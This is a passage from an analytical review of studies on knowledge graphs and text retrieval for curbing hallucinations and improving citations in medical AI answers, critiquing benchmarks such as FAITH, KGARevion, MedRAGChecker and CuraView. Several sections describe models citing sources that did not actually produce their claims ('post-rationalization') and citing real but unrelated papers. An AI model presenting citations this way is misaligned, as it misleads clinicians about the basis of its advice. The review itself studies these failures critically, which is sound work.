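All three differences were statistically significant. Even so, finding no cases among 78 answers doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a system produces unsupported content in a share *u* of its answers, the probability of 78 clean answers in a row is (1 − *u*)⁷⁸. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *u* at which this probability falls to 5%:

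*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/78) = 0.038

The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3.8%, or roughly one answer in 26. This bound applies only to questions like those in the test and assumes the specialists noticed every unsupported statement. If they would notice only three out of four affected answers, the bound rises to 5.0%.

The comparison can't isolate the graph's contribution. The baseline model received no documents and no instruction to rely only on supplied evidence, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the retrieval and the instruction separately. A fairer comparison would have given the baseline passages from the same 142 publications and the same strict prompt.

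The questions also favoured the graph. The team wrote them from the publications used to build it, so the graph was likely to contain the answers. A quarter of the questions asked about the source of a piece of evidence. A model without access to the publications would often have to guess the source, which could easily produce unsupported content.

Given these advantages, an average accuracy of 3.05 out of 5 is low. The standard deviation was 1.88, which suggests a mix of very good and very poor answers. Some of the poor ones may have been abstentions, in which the system admitted to insufficient evidence and left the clinician without the information they asked for. A system that abstained on every question would have no unsupported content, so the figure for unsupported content is hard to interpret without the abstention rate, which Li and colleagues don't report.

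### Large reductions with text alone

The missing comparison with text retrieval matters because text retrieval can greatly reduce hallucinations without a graph. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) gave five models 50 questions based on the German guideline for oral cancer. Each model answered with and without passages from the guideline. A blinded automated judge found hallucinated content in 42% of the answers without the passages and 4% of those with them. Accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models, but hallucinations fell in all five.

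These percentages aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because the questions, models and judges were different. But they make it plausible that ordinary passages would have removed most of the 11 unsupported answers.

Vollmer and colleagues also found that their blinding had failed, a problem that affects many blinded studies. They removed all citations from the answers, but their experts still correctly guessed 98.5% of the time which ones had used the guideline. The team therefore based its conclusions on measures that didn't depend on the human ratings. In the influenza study, the graph system's answers followed a set format and could include evidence sources, but Li and colleagues report no test of whether their specialists could recognise them. The Mayo Clinic comparison of the text and hybrid systems is less vulnerable, since both used passages and wrote answers of similar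 length. The graph system's much shorter answers there would have been easier to spot.

Text retrieval isn't always a strong baseline, though. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), 18 medical experts made more than 80,000 annotations of the output of widely used text retrieval systems. Their annotations showed that standard retrieval may not improve a model's answers and can make them worse. When models drew on irrelevant passages, their statements became less factual, with a drop of over 8% for Llama 3.1. Answers also became 1–5% less complete when the system retrieved a relevant passage but the model didn't cite it, possibly because other passages interfered. A graph system that outperforms one of these text systems may still be worse than a well-tuned text system.

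### The evidence across 44 studies

The broadest summary is a systematic review by Basu and Huynh (2026), *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*. It covers 44 studies published up to April 2025, of which 12 involved knowledge graphs and 18 involved text retrieval. The reported reductions in hallucinations were 25–45% with knowledge graphs and 30–50% with text retrieval.

The two ranges overlap and come from studies with different questions and definitions, so they don't show that text retrieval is slightly better. A percentage reduction also leaves out the starting rate. A 40% reduction would lower a rate of 42% to about 25%, but a rate of 14% to about 8%.

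Basu and Huynh rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and seven as low. They considered the studies too varied to pool into one estimate, and they warn that researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Seven of the 44 are reviews, so some experiments may count more than once. For systems with human oversight, a table in Basu and Huynh's review gives 85–95% as the reduction in hallucinations, but the text gives the same range as the systems' accuracy.

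One finding in the review is more informative than the ranges. Graphs helped more with questions about facts than with questions that required reasoning.

### Errors that more facts may not fix

Kim and colleagues offer a possible reason. They tested 11 models on seven medical tasks and had physicians examine the hallucinations that remained. The physicians traced 64–72% of these to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge. If retrieval fixes only gaps in knowledge, even perfect retrieval would leave about two-thirds of those errors in place.

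That calculation is rough because nobody gave the models the missing facts to see which errors disappeared. A graph might also help with some causal errors by laying out the steps between a cause and its effect. But asking the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the same study's comparisons, and because this gave them no new facts, it supports the conclusion drawn from the calculation.

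The study also used 20 published case reports from Massachusetts General Hospital, which provided examples of such errors. When asked to put events in order, a model left a patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use out of a timeline about opioid addiction. In another case, it treated simultaneous events as if they had happened one after another. It also omitted a greatly raised lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The model already had these details in the case report, so searching for more medical facts wouldn't have supplied anything missing.

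*Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* describes an even simpler case, in which a patient's cough began before they started taking enalapril, a blood pressure drug well known for causing coughs. Some models still attributed the cough to the drug and recommended stopping it, which could leave the patient without a treatment they need and the real cause undiagnosed.

A knowledge graph could easily make this error worse. A search for enalapril and cough would return (enalapril, can cause, cough), which is true and appears to confirm the model's mistake. A program that checks the answer by looking for a matching triple would find one. But the triple doesn't show that enalapril caused this patient's cough, so the diagnosis is still unsupported.

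The system needs the order of two events in the patient's history. A patient graph that stores dates, as *CliCARE* does, could record when the cough began and when the treatment started. An ordinary program could then rule out the drug as the original cause by comparing the two dates.

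## Tracing a medical claim to its source

A doctor who reads that enalapril can cause a cough may want to know the source of that claim. A graph can provide it if its builder stores the source with the fact on the edge. The program then writes the source's identifier beside the triple in the prompt, with an instruction to keep it, and the model copies it next to the claim in its answer. The identifier is often a PMID, the number PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. A PMID leads to exactly one paper, so a program can look it up in seconds.

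*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph designed around these identifiers. Each edge holds a list of PMIDs, a sample quotation from an abstract, the names of the models that extracted the fact, and a grade of gold, silver or bronze. The answering model receives all this evidence as text and prints the PMID and grade after a claim. It doesn't print the quotation, so the reader still has to find the supporting sentence in the paper.

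### Four properties of a citation

| Property | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The cited paper exists | Look up the identifier |
| The paper is on the topic | Read its title or keywords |
| The paper supports the claim | Compare the claim with the text |
| The model relied on the paper | Change or remove the evidence and ask again |

Suppose an answer warns against propranolol in asthma and cites a PMID. The PMID might not exist, or it might belong to an unrelated paper about knee surgery. It might belong to a study of cardioselective beta-blockers in asthma, which is relevant but doesn't support a claim about propranolol. Or the paper might fully support the warning, but the model generated the warning from its training data and only then searched for a matching paper.

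*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this last case post-rationalization. Its example is a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports the answer. This does little harm to a reader checking one claim, because a supporting paper justifies the claim however the model arrived at it. It matters more when the evidence changes, because the model may repeat the old advice from memory after someone has corrected the source.

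Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to fix post-rationalization, where a model cites a passage that didn't produce its sentence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents, trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, with the models they started from. Post-rationalization didn't fall significantly in any of the 12 comparisons, and in one it rose by three percentage points. The reward didn't depend on whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

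Even a citation with all four properties may not suit the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats suitability as a separate question that depends on the source's study design, date and population.

### Recalled identifiers and copied ones

Ahmed and colleagues wrote 36 clinical scenarios about three pairs of rare diseases that doctors easily confuse: myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome; Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy; and Guillain-Barré syndrome and chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy (CIDP). A specialist refined 22 of the scenarios.

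The team first tested five frontier models without the graph. Four answered without being asked to cite sources, and none of them gave a relevant PMID. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 89 references by author and year, but the team could not match any to a specific publication. The team then asked three models to cite a PMID for every claim. The last row shows GPT-4.1 with the graph.

| Model | PMIDs | Relevant | Real paper, unrelated field | No such paper |
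|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with the graph | 203 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the unrelated papers are worse than no citation, because a doctor who spot-checks one will find a real paper and may not notice that it concerns another disease.

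The model with the graph could copy PMIDs from its prompt, while the other models had to produce them from parametric knowledge. The team had also collected the graph's papers by searching PubMed for these six diseases, so any PMID copied from it was almost certain to exist and be on the topic. The 100% result shows that the model copied accurately, but it doesn't show whether the papers supported its claims.

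The relevance test was also coarse, because a program looked for neuromuscular terms in each paper's title without checking that the paper matched the claim. One of the neurologists rating the answers noticed that a claim about the outlook in Guillain-Barré syndrome cited a gold-graded paper on ocular myasthenia gravis. Ahmed and colleagues treat this as a retrieval error. However, the system's instructions use the same PMID and grade in their example citation, so the model may have copied it.

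### Claims without a citation

Only 37% of the claims in the graph system's answers cited a PMID. The share was 58% for treatment questions and 19% for questions about how a disease progresses. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless put the system's verifiability at 100%. They reason that the model wrote every answer from edges that have PMIDs, and that the system stores the full list of those edges for each question. An uncited sentence may combine two cited facts, and a reader can find both in the list.

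This argument has some merit, because a stored list helps anyone who investigates an error later. But the list shows only what the model received, and not which parts it used. The model also had instructions to add its own clinical expertise and mark it as such. The graph contained about 60% of the clinical features on the team's checklist, while the answers contained 72%. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the model can fill such gaps from parametric knowledge. A claim that the model added itself has no graph edge to trace. For the other uncited claims, the reader has to search a list that draws on an average of 199 papers per scenario.

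The team estimates that a doctor would need 70 minutes to check the 28 claims in a typical answer by hand, and that the graph cuts this time by 50–64%. But even if checking the 37% of claims with citations took no time, checking the rest would take 44 minutes, a saving of 37%. The estimate therefore assumes that the stored list also speeds up checking the uncited claims.

The paper's main score, the "provenance gap", combines coverage and citation:

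gap = max(*coverage* − *r* · *cited share*, 0)

Coverage is the share of expected clinical features that an answer mentions, and *r* is a weight for how reliable the system's citations are, set at 0.97 for the graph. The average gap was 0.743 for GPT-4.1 without evidence and 0.366 with the graph. A lower gap is meant to indicate a better answer, but leaving out expected features can also lower it. One graph answer about muscular dystrophy covered only 38% of the expected features and still got a perfect score of zero.

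Coverage did not differ significantly between answers generated without evidence (74.3%), with text passages (68.8%) and with the graph (71.7%). In this study, the graph made answers easier to check but not more complete.

### Not contradicted, but not always supported

The team sampled 200 pairs of claims and cited papers to test whether the papers supported the claims. GPT-4.1, which had also written the answers, compared each claim with the abstract of its cited paper.

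| Verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract directly supports the claim | 106 | 53% |
| The abstract neither supports nor contradicts it | 92 | 46% |
| The abstract contradicts it | 2 | 1% |

The paper's abstract reports "99% claim-support agreement", which is the sum of the first two rows. The better figure for support is 53% (95% confidence interval 46–60%), because avoiding contradiction is too easy a test. A paper on knee surgery would almost never contradict a claim about myasthenia gravis, so most of Claude Opus 4.6's unrelated citations would probably have passed that test too.

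The 53% figure may be too low, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, because the abstract of a guideline often describes its scope instead of its recommendations, so the full text may support a claim that the abstract doesn't mention. But the middle row also contains real mistakes. The neurologist had flagged two papers, including the one on ocular myasthenia gravis, as poor sources for the claims they accompanied, and all seven of their appearances in the sample fell into that row. In one of the two contradictions, the answer correctly stated that Guillain-Barré syndrome reaches its worst point within two to four weeks but cited a review of CIDP, which develops over eight weeks or more.

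If 37% of claims have a citation and 53% of citations have an abstract that states the claim, a reader can confirm roughly 20% of claims (0.37 × 0.53) from an abstract alone. The true figure could differ because the team balanced the sample across diseases and grades.

### What the grades measure

An edge is gold if it comes from a curated source, such as the reference work GeneReviews, or if it was extracted from a paper and matches a fact from a curated source. It is silver if at least two models extracted it or at least two papers contain it, and bronze if only one model extracted it, from only one paper. Of the edges retrieved for the 36 scenarios, 2.2% were gold, 8.7% silver and 89.2% bronze.

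These grades describe how a fact entered the graph, not how strong the research behind it is. An edge from a single case report is silver if two models extract it, while an edge from a large trial is bronze if only one model does. The system also translates the grades into the high, moderate and low levels of GRADE, a standard scale for the certainty of medical evidence, so a doctor who knows that scale could easily misread them. Models can also agree on a wrong triple, as they did in Hu and colleagues' tests.

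In the audit, abstracts directly supported 67% of bronze citations, 36% of silver and none of the seven gold. The gold result means little because five of the seven cited the same guideline and the other two cited the misplaced paper on ocular myasthenia gravis. Still, the audit provides no evidence that higher-graded citations are better supported.

The grades can also keep outdated advice in the graph. When a fact from a paper conflicts with a curated edge, the program discards the new fact and keeps the curated edge with its gold grade, even if that edge is out of date.

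### The neurologists' ratings

Two senior neurologists and a trainee from one German hospital rated answers from 1 to 5 without being told which system had written them. These are their average scores for verifiability, meaning how well a reader can trace each claim to a published source:

| Rater | Answers in the set | GPT-4.1 without evidence | GPT-4.1 with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| First senior neurologist | 36 | 2.35 | 4.00 |
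| Trainee | 72 | 3.03 | 3.69 |
| Second senior neurologist | 11 | 2.50 | 3.80 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Both senior neurologists also found the graph answers significantly more useful for making decisions. No rater saw a significant difference in safety, completeness or detail about timing. The timing result casts doubt on the same paper's automated count of 577 time-specific claims in the graph answers and none in the others. The neurologists gave the answers without evidence 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for timing, which is hard to explain if those answers contained no such claims.

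The raters could not see the system's name but could see the PMIDs, and their instructions defined verifiability as traceability to a source. Answers with PMIDs were therefore likely to score higher whether or not the papers supported the claims. The trainee took marks off answers that cited sources for facts every specialist knows. Ahmed and colleagues reasonably reply that such citations are meant for doctors who rarely see these diseases.

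In the OpenEvidence comparison by Feng and colleagues, doctors agreed much less about verifiability than about the other four qualities they rated. Agreement beyond chance was 9% for verifiability and 23–38% for the others. This may be because about two-thirds of the doctors saw only the text of the answers, without any citations.

### Fifteen false statements

The team also inserted 15 false statements into the graph evidence, five for each pair of diseases. Some swapped the antibodies of two diseases, and others reversed the ages at which patients lose the ability to walk. GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer in 12 cases (80%), mixed true and false information in one, and repeated the false statement in two. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% rate is wide, from 55% to 93%.

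Both failures concerned treatment. In one, the model repeated the false claim that corticosteroids are contraindicated in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard care. In the other, it recommended corticosteroids as the first treatment for Guillain-Barré syndrome and dismissed immunoglobulin, which does work.

This resistance makes the model safer, but it also makes its answers harder to trace to a source. The unchanged answers suggest that the model did not rely on the altered statements, and Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to its parametric knowledge. If they are right, some of the citations in its ordinary answers may also be post-rationalized. The 80% figure also shouldn't be applied to unfamiliar facts, because models readily accepted false trial evidence and fictitious drugs in other tests.

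Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 errors as detectable because a doctor could follow a suspicious recommendation back to its source. They base their case for safety more on this audit trail than on resistance. But the trail works only if the doctor becomes suspicious, opens the source and finds that it doesn't match the claim. No doctors tried to do this in the experiment.

### Whether traceability needs a graph

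The paper concludes that "traceability requires graph structure, not just document access". This conclusion rests on a third version of the system, which gave GPT-4.1 text passages from overlapping sources and produced no verifiable citations. But the team supplied those passages without their PMIDs, so the model had no identifiers to copy, and the prompt suggested phrases such as "per GeneReviews". This version also received only ten passages of 500 characters each, while the graph version received at least 181 edges on average. A fair test would attach the PMIDs to the passages and give both versions the same instruction to keep them.

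A graph still has advantages for this job because it attaches sources to individual facts instead of whole passages and can link several papers to one fact. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that structure alone is not enough, and they attribute the benefit to combining it with verified identifiers and grades. Their experiment doesn't test these parts separately.

Text systems can certainly cite PMIDs when they have them. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, report on a competition in which teams answered 30 health questions from the public using PubMed abstracts. Each sentence could cite up to three papers, and experts judged the citations. The share that supported their sentences ranged from 22.6% to 92.4%, and between 1% and 7% contradicted them. Four entries show how far being on the topic can differ from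 giving support:

| Team and model | Cited papers on the topic | Citations that support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 85.5% |
| hltcoe-rerank, GPT-5 | 94.8% | 70.0% |
| uniud, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 29.4% |

The 53% from the graph audit falls in the middle of the competition's range. The questions and judges were different, so this doesn't show that the graph did worse than the best text systems, but it also gives no evidence that a graph improves support. The choice of judge can also change the result. An automated judge rated 77% of the uniud entry's citations as supportive, while the experts accepted 29%.

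Commercial models with web search have similar problems. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that, even with search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that models without web access produced working web addresses only 40–70% of the time. Search fixed the invalid addresses for GPT-4, but it still made unsupported statements.

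A stricter approach is to make the model quote its source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions written from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with sections of those guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. An ordinary program checked whether the quotation appeared in the cited section, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim.

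| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Opus 5 scores almost perfectly on the lenient measure but poorly on the strict one, much as the graph audit produced both 99% and 53%. Its quotations usually supported part of the claim but not every detail. The missing support was often elsewhere in the same guideline sections. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

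A graph could use the same method. Ahmed and colleagues' system already stores a quotation on each edge. If it printed that quotation with the PMID, a reader could see at once whether the quoted words support the claim.

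## Checking a finished answer against a graph

After a model has written its answer, a program can also compare the answer with a graph and look for claims that the graph supports or contradicts. This works on answers from any model, including one that received no graph facts.

Suppose a model's answer is that propranolol treats high blood pressure and is safe for people with asthma. The check takes four steps:

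1. A language model splits the answer into single claims, here (propranolol, treats, hypertension) and (propranolol, safe in, asthma).
2. The program links the drug and the two conditions to nodes in the graph.
3. It searches for an edge or a path between the two ends of each claim.
4. It compares the relations it finds with the relation in the claim.

The first claim matches an edge, and the second conflicts with (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma). The system can flag the second claim for a reader, have the model revise it, or withhold the whole answer, which also removes the correct claim about blood pressure. The check repeats the extraction and linking steps, so it has the same weaknesses. If the model drops a "not" while splitting the answer, the program will check a claim that isn't in the answer.

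### Claims that the graph does not contain

Often the graph has no edge between the entities in a claim. This doesn't make the claim false, so a checker needs a third verdict besides "supported" and "refuted". *LLMpedia* (2026), a paper on the general knowledge of language models, calls this verdict "insufficient". Its instructions allow "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim. Without that rule, a judging model tends to treat claims as errors when the evidence doesn't mention them.

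How suspicious a missing edge should be depends on how complete the graph is. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true, and the graph holds a share *c* of the true facts and no false ones. The probability that a claim with no match is false is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *c*))

If the graph holds 60% of the facts, 22% of unmatched claims are false and the rest are true. The false share rises to 69% if the graph holds 95% of the facts.

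A graph's completeness also varies with the kind of claim. PrimeKG's sources date from 2021, so it can't confirm anything about a drug approved in 2026. A rare side effect may appear in only one or two papers, which an extraction program can easily miss. A graph that holds only the general warning about beta-blockers in asthma would appear to contradict the Glasgow formulary's exception for cardioselective ones. A checker that penalises missing edges therefore penalises new, rare and carefully qualified claims most, and these are often the ones a doctor most needs.

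The same problem can arise when the graph contains the fact but the search program doesn't return it. In an experiment reported in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026), a model judged 720 biomedical statements using lists of edges from PrimeKG. With complete lists, it recognised 91.1% of the true statements. When the search program limited each list to 12 edges, the model recognised 48.3%, apparently because it treated an omitted relation as absent. PrimeKG lists a median of 43 side effects per drug, so the short list left out the relevant one for 78% of the true statements about side effects. The model's accuracy on side-effect statements was 64.2% with the short list and 72.5% with no list. Warning it that the evidence might be incomplete helped with only one of the three types of statement.

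When a graph lacks a necessary edge, a program can look for the missing fact in text. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proposes this for general-knowledge graphs. The program retrieves passages, tests whether they support the proposed fact, and looks for conflicts with the rest of the graph. It abstains if it finds no support.

### How FAITH scores a claim

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a system that gives each claim a score instead of a verdict. GPT-4o extracts the claims in several rounds, guided by five examples that clinicians wrote, and reviews its list for mistakes. FAITH matches the entities in the claims to UMLS concepts. If it can't match an entity, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

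For each remaining claim, the program finds the shortest path between the two entities. The score depends on three quantities:

- **Relation similarity (*S*)** is the average cosine similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim.
- **Co-occurrence (*u*)** measures how closely a relation on the path is tied to the claim's relation in the graph as a whole.
- **Centrality (*PR*)** is the PageRank of an entity in the middle of the path. PageRank is a measure of how well connected a node is, and a path through a very general entity such as "disease" is weak evidence.

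When a single edge joins the two entities, there is no entity in the middle, and the formula reduces to a product. If the relation similarity is 0.6 and the co-occurrence is 0.8:

score = *S* × *u* = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

For a path of two edges, the formula is

score = *S* / (e^(100 × *PR*) / *u*₁ + 1 / *u*₂)

Suppose the relations on the path have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the claim's relation, so *S* is 0.5. Let the co-occurrences be 0.8 and 0.5, and the middle entity's PageRank 0.002:

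score = 0.5 / (1.221 / 0.8 + 1 / 0.5) = 0.5 / 3.527 = 0.14

The longer path scores much lower, mainly because each edge adds a term to the denominator. With a PageRank of 0.02, the score would fall to 0.04. But few real entities are that central. FAITH uses a version of the UMLS with 3.4 million concepts, and PageRank values normally sum to 1, so an entity would need over 3,000 times the average PageRank to increase its term by even 10%. The penalty for general entities therefore probably affects very few paths.

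The score for the whole answer is the average of its claims' scores. This can hide a dangerous mistake, since nine claims at 0.5 and one at −0.5 still average 0.4. Leaving out unmatched claims can also hide mistakes, because if the program can match only two of an answer's ten claims, those two determine the score. A developer should report the number of unchecked claims beside the score.

### Telling "indicated" from "contraindicated"

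FAITH's scores can range from −1 to 1, and a negative score is meant to indicate a contradiction. Everything in the formula except *S* is positive, so a score can be negative only if *S* is. The method could therefore miss the contradiction in the propranolol example. The false claim (propranolol, indicated in, asthma) would lead the program to the edge (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma). "Indicated" and "contraindicated" are opposites, but they appear in similar sentences, and programs that turn words into vectors often place such words close together. If their similarity were 0.8 and the co-occurrence 0.8, the false claim would score 0.64, higher than the true claim in the one-edge calculation.

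Zhou and colleagues use this pair of relations to explain why path length alone is not enough and why they added *S*, but the paper's main text doesn't test whether *S* distinguishes the two. A developer could avoid relying on *S* by listing pairs of opposing relations in advance. The program would then report a conflict whenever the claim has one relation and the graph has its opposite, regardless of their similarity. Developers also need to choose the path carefully, because a path between two entities does not prove a claim about them.

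### What FAITH's scores can be used for

Twenty UK clinicians used a five-point scale to rate answers to 16 medical questions from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, well above every other automated measure in the comparison. BLEU-4, which measures wording shared with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.081. FAITH's correlation accounts for about 48% of the variation in the ratings, so its scores are more useful for comparing models across many answers than for judging a single answer.

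The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each answer that had a factual flaw. This claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time, but that is a lenient test if an answer has only six or seven claims. On a stricter test, FAITH had a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%.

Zhou and colleagues then took the lowest-scoring 5% to 50% of GPT-4o's answers to MedQA and either withheld them or had the model answer again with facts from the graph. Both methods raised accuracy, and selecting answers by FAITH score worked better than selecting them by the model's own uncertainty. The paper shows these gains only in plots. It also reports that the factual quality of the explanations improved, but that quality was measured with FAITH itself, and removing the lowest-scoring answers raises the average score of the rest even if the scores are inaccurate.

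To see how much the graph matters, the team repeated its experiments with PrimeKG and another public graph. The ranking of the five tested models stayed the same, but FAITH's performance changed. Deleting 20% of the nodes in the UMLS graph or adding 20% false edges made the results worse. The paper doesn't report the same harm from deleting 20% of the edges, possibly because a dense graph usually offers another path. If so, FAITH can tolerate missing edges, but its score may be a poor indicator of whether the graph contains the exact fact in the claim.

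### Checking facts before the model answers

KGARevion (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the system that ReGraM outperformed, checks a model's facts before the model answers. A language model first writes triples relevant to the question, with a separate set for each answer option. A second version of the model, trained on the graph, then labels each triple true or false. The system discards or revises the false ones and answers from the triples that remain.

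KGARevion reviews a triple with a trained model rather than looking it up in the graph. The model receives vectors for the two entities and their relation, arranged so that the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's. It can therefore accept a plausible fact that the graph lacks, but it could also accept a plausible falsehood. If either entity has no match in the graph, KGARevion keeps the triple because the graph may be incomplete. These unchecked triples can then influence the answer, whereas FAITH excludes such claims from its score.

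The main measure was accuracy on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. These averages, calculated from the published scores, are for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 51.9% |
| With its own triples, unreviewed | 49.4% |
| With reviewed triples | 52.7% |
| With review and one round of revision | 58.3% |

Having the model write down facts without checking them made its answers slightly worse. Review alone added about 3 points, and revision then added nearly 6 more. Su and colleagues credit review with a 9% gain, which is closer to the effect of both steps together. The average benefit was smaller for a stronger model, about 2% with GPT-4 Turbo. The results may also be hard to reproduce. KGARevion scored 61.8% on MedQA in Su and colleagues' paper, but 51.7% when Lee and colleagues ran it with the same language model to compare it with ReGraM.

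The main limitation is that the experiments counted correct answers but didn't count false statements. A reviewed triple doesn't guarantee that the final answer follows from it, and the system doesn't check the answer after writing it.

### Combining passages with a graph

A checker can also use the passages that the system retrieved. MedRAGChecker, which first appeared in January 2026, gives each claim two scores between 0 and 1. Small language models judge how well the retrieved passages support the claim, and a separate program judges how well it fits a graph. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, combine the two as follows:

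logit(combined) = β · logit(text) + (1 − β) · logit(graph)

Here logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches scores near 0 and 1 so that a confident score has more influence. The weight β sets the balance between text and graph.

In one example, the system correctly rejected the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can lead to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in these children. The retrieved passages did not mention the syndrome, and the text score was 0.93. The graph score was 0.05 and the combined score was 0.18, which implies a β of about 0.26.

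The graph can also lower the score of a true claim that it doesn't cover. Ji and colleagues therefore add a selective rule that uses the graph only when the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3. They tested two sources of graph facts. DRKG, built for finding new uses for drugs, covered 62.7% of the pairs of entities in the claims, and BioPortal, a large collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The table gives the share of claims that the checker marked as contradicted in answers from three medical models:

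| Evidence | Med-Qwen2 | Med42 | Meditron3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 20.7% | 24.3% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| Passages and DRKG | 10.4% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 21.1% |
| Passages and BioPortal | 20.8% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Passages and BioPortal, selective rule | 9.1% | 22.4% | 13.5% | 15.0% |

The paper calls these figures hallucination rates, but they are based on the checker's own verdicts, so a lower rate doesn't mean the answers improved. Meditron3's rate nearly doubled with DRKG and barely moved with BioPortal, which fits the idea that an incomplete graph creates false contradictions. However, Med-Qwen2's rate halved with DRKG.

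Ji and colleagues attribute the nine-point difference between the graphs (34.2% against 25.2%) to coverage. But the DRKG average includes a fourth model that the paper excludes elsewhere, and only the BioPortal version had the selective rule. Without the rule, the two graphs' averages for the three models in the table differ by less than a point. The rule's benefit is also hard to explain, because the rule as published can only lower a claim's support, which shouldn't reduce the number of contradictions. Something else must have changed as well.

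The human judgments don't settle such questions, because the reported figures appear inconsistent. On claims where adding the graph changed the verdict, annotators reportedly agreed with the new verdict 69.8% of the time and with the old one 63.4%. A person's label can match at most one of two different verdicts, so these shares can't add up to more than 100%, yet they total 133.2%. The system's main limit is that its small models were poor at recognising contradictions, with an F-score of 41.3% against GPT-4.1's labels. The Reye's syndrome example shows what a graph could add to text, but the averages don't establish how often it does so.

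### Checking against the patient's own record

A general graph can't show whether a hospital summary lists the wrong dose for a particular patient. *CuraView*, a system by Ye, Kong and colleagues (May 2026), builds a separate graph from each patient's records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. It then checks each sentence of the patient's discharge summary, the document a hospital writes when someone goes home, and grades it as strong support, weak support, no support or contradiction.

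For the test, a language model planted errors in the summaries of 50 patients (1,103 sentences in total), for example by changing pneumonia to tuberculosis or aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg. A version of Qwen3-14B trained for the task found 90.9% of the planted contradictions, with a precision of 76.5%, so nearly one flag in four was wrong.

The paper compares the resulting F-score of 0.831 with 0.639 for a system that searched the same records as plain text. Most of that gap comes from differences other than the graph. The text system used a different model without special training, and the two scores cover different sets of errors. When both systems used Qwen3-Plus and looked for all types of error, the scores were 0.658 with the graph and 0.639 with text. The graph system did much worse when its graph was badly built, though. Better instructions for extraction raised its F-score from 0.553 to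 0.791. In one patient's graph, they reduced 240 entities to 58 by merging duplicates and grouping related blood tests.

Performance also varied by type of error. The F-score was 0.594 for medication errors but only 0.154 for reversed negations and 0.111 for invented events. These scores are much lower than the overall score, perhaps because the model often flagged the right sentence but named the wrong type of error. Invented events may be the most important type in practice. In summaries that another model, Meditron-7B, wrote for 25 patients, CuraView flagged 45 errors and classified 38 of them as invented events, though no doctor confirmed the flags.

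An invented event is hard to detect because the patient's record usually contains nothing that contradicts it. A missing entry in that record is stronger evidence that something didn't happen than a missing entry in a general graph, since a hospital should have a record of any operation it performed. But hospitals don't record everything in a separate field. For example, CuraView flagged a true statement that a patient had received fluids through a drip for dehydration. The procedure records had no entry for the drip, although the discharge instructions implied it.

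### False alarms when errors are rare

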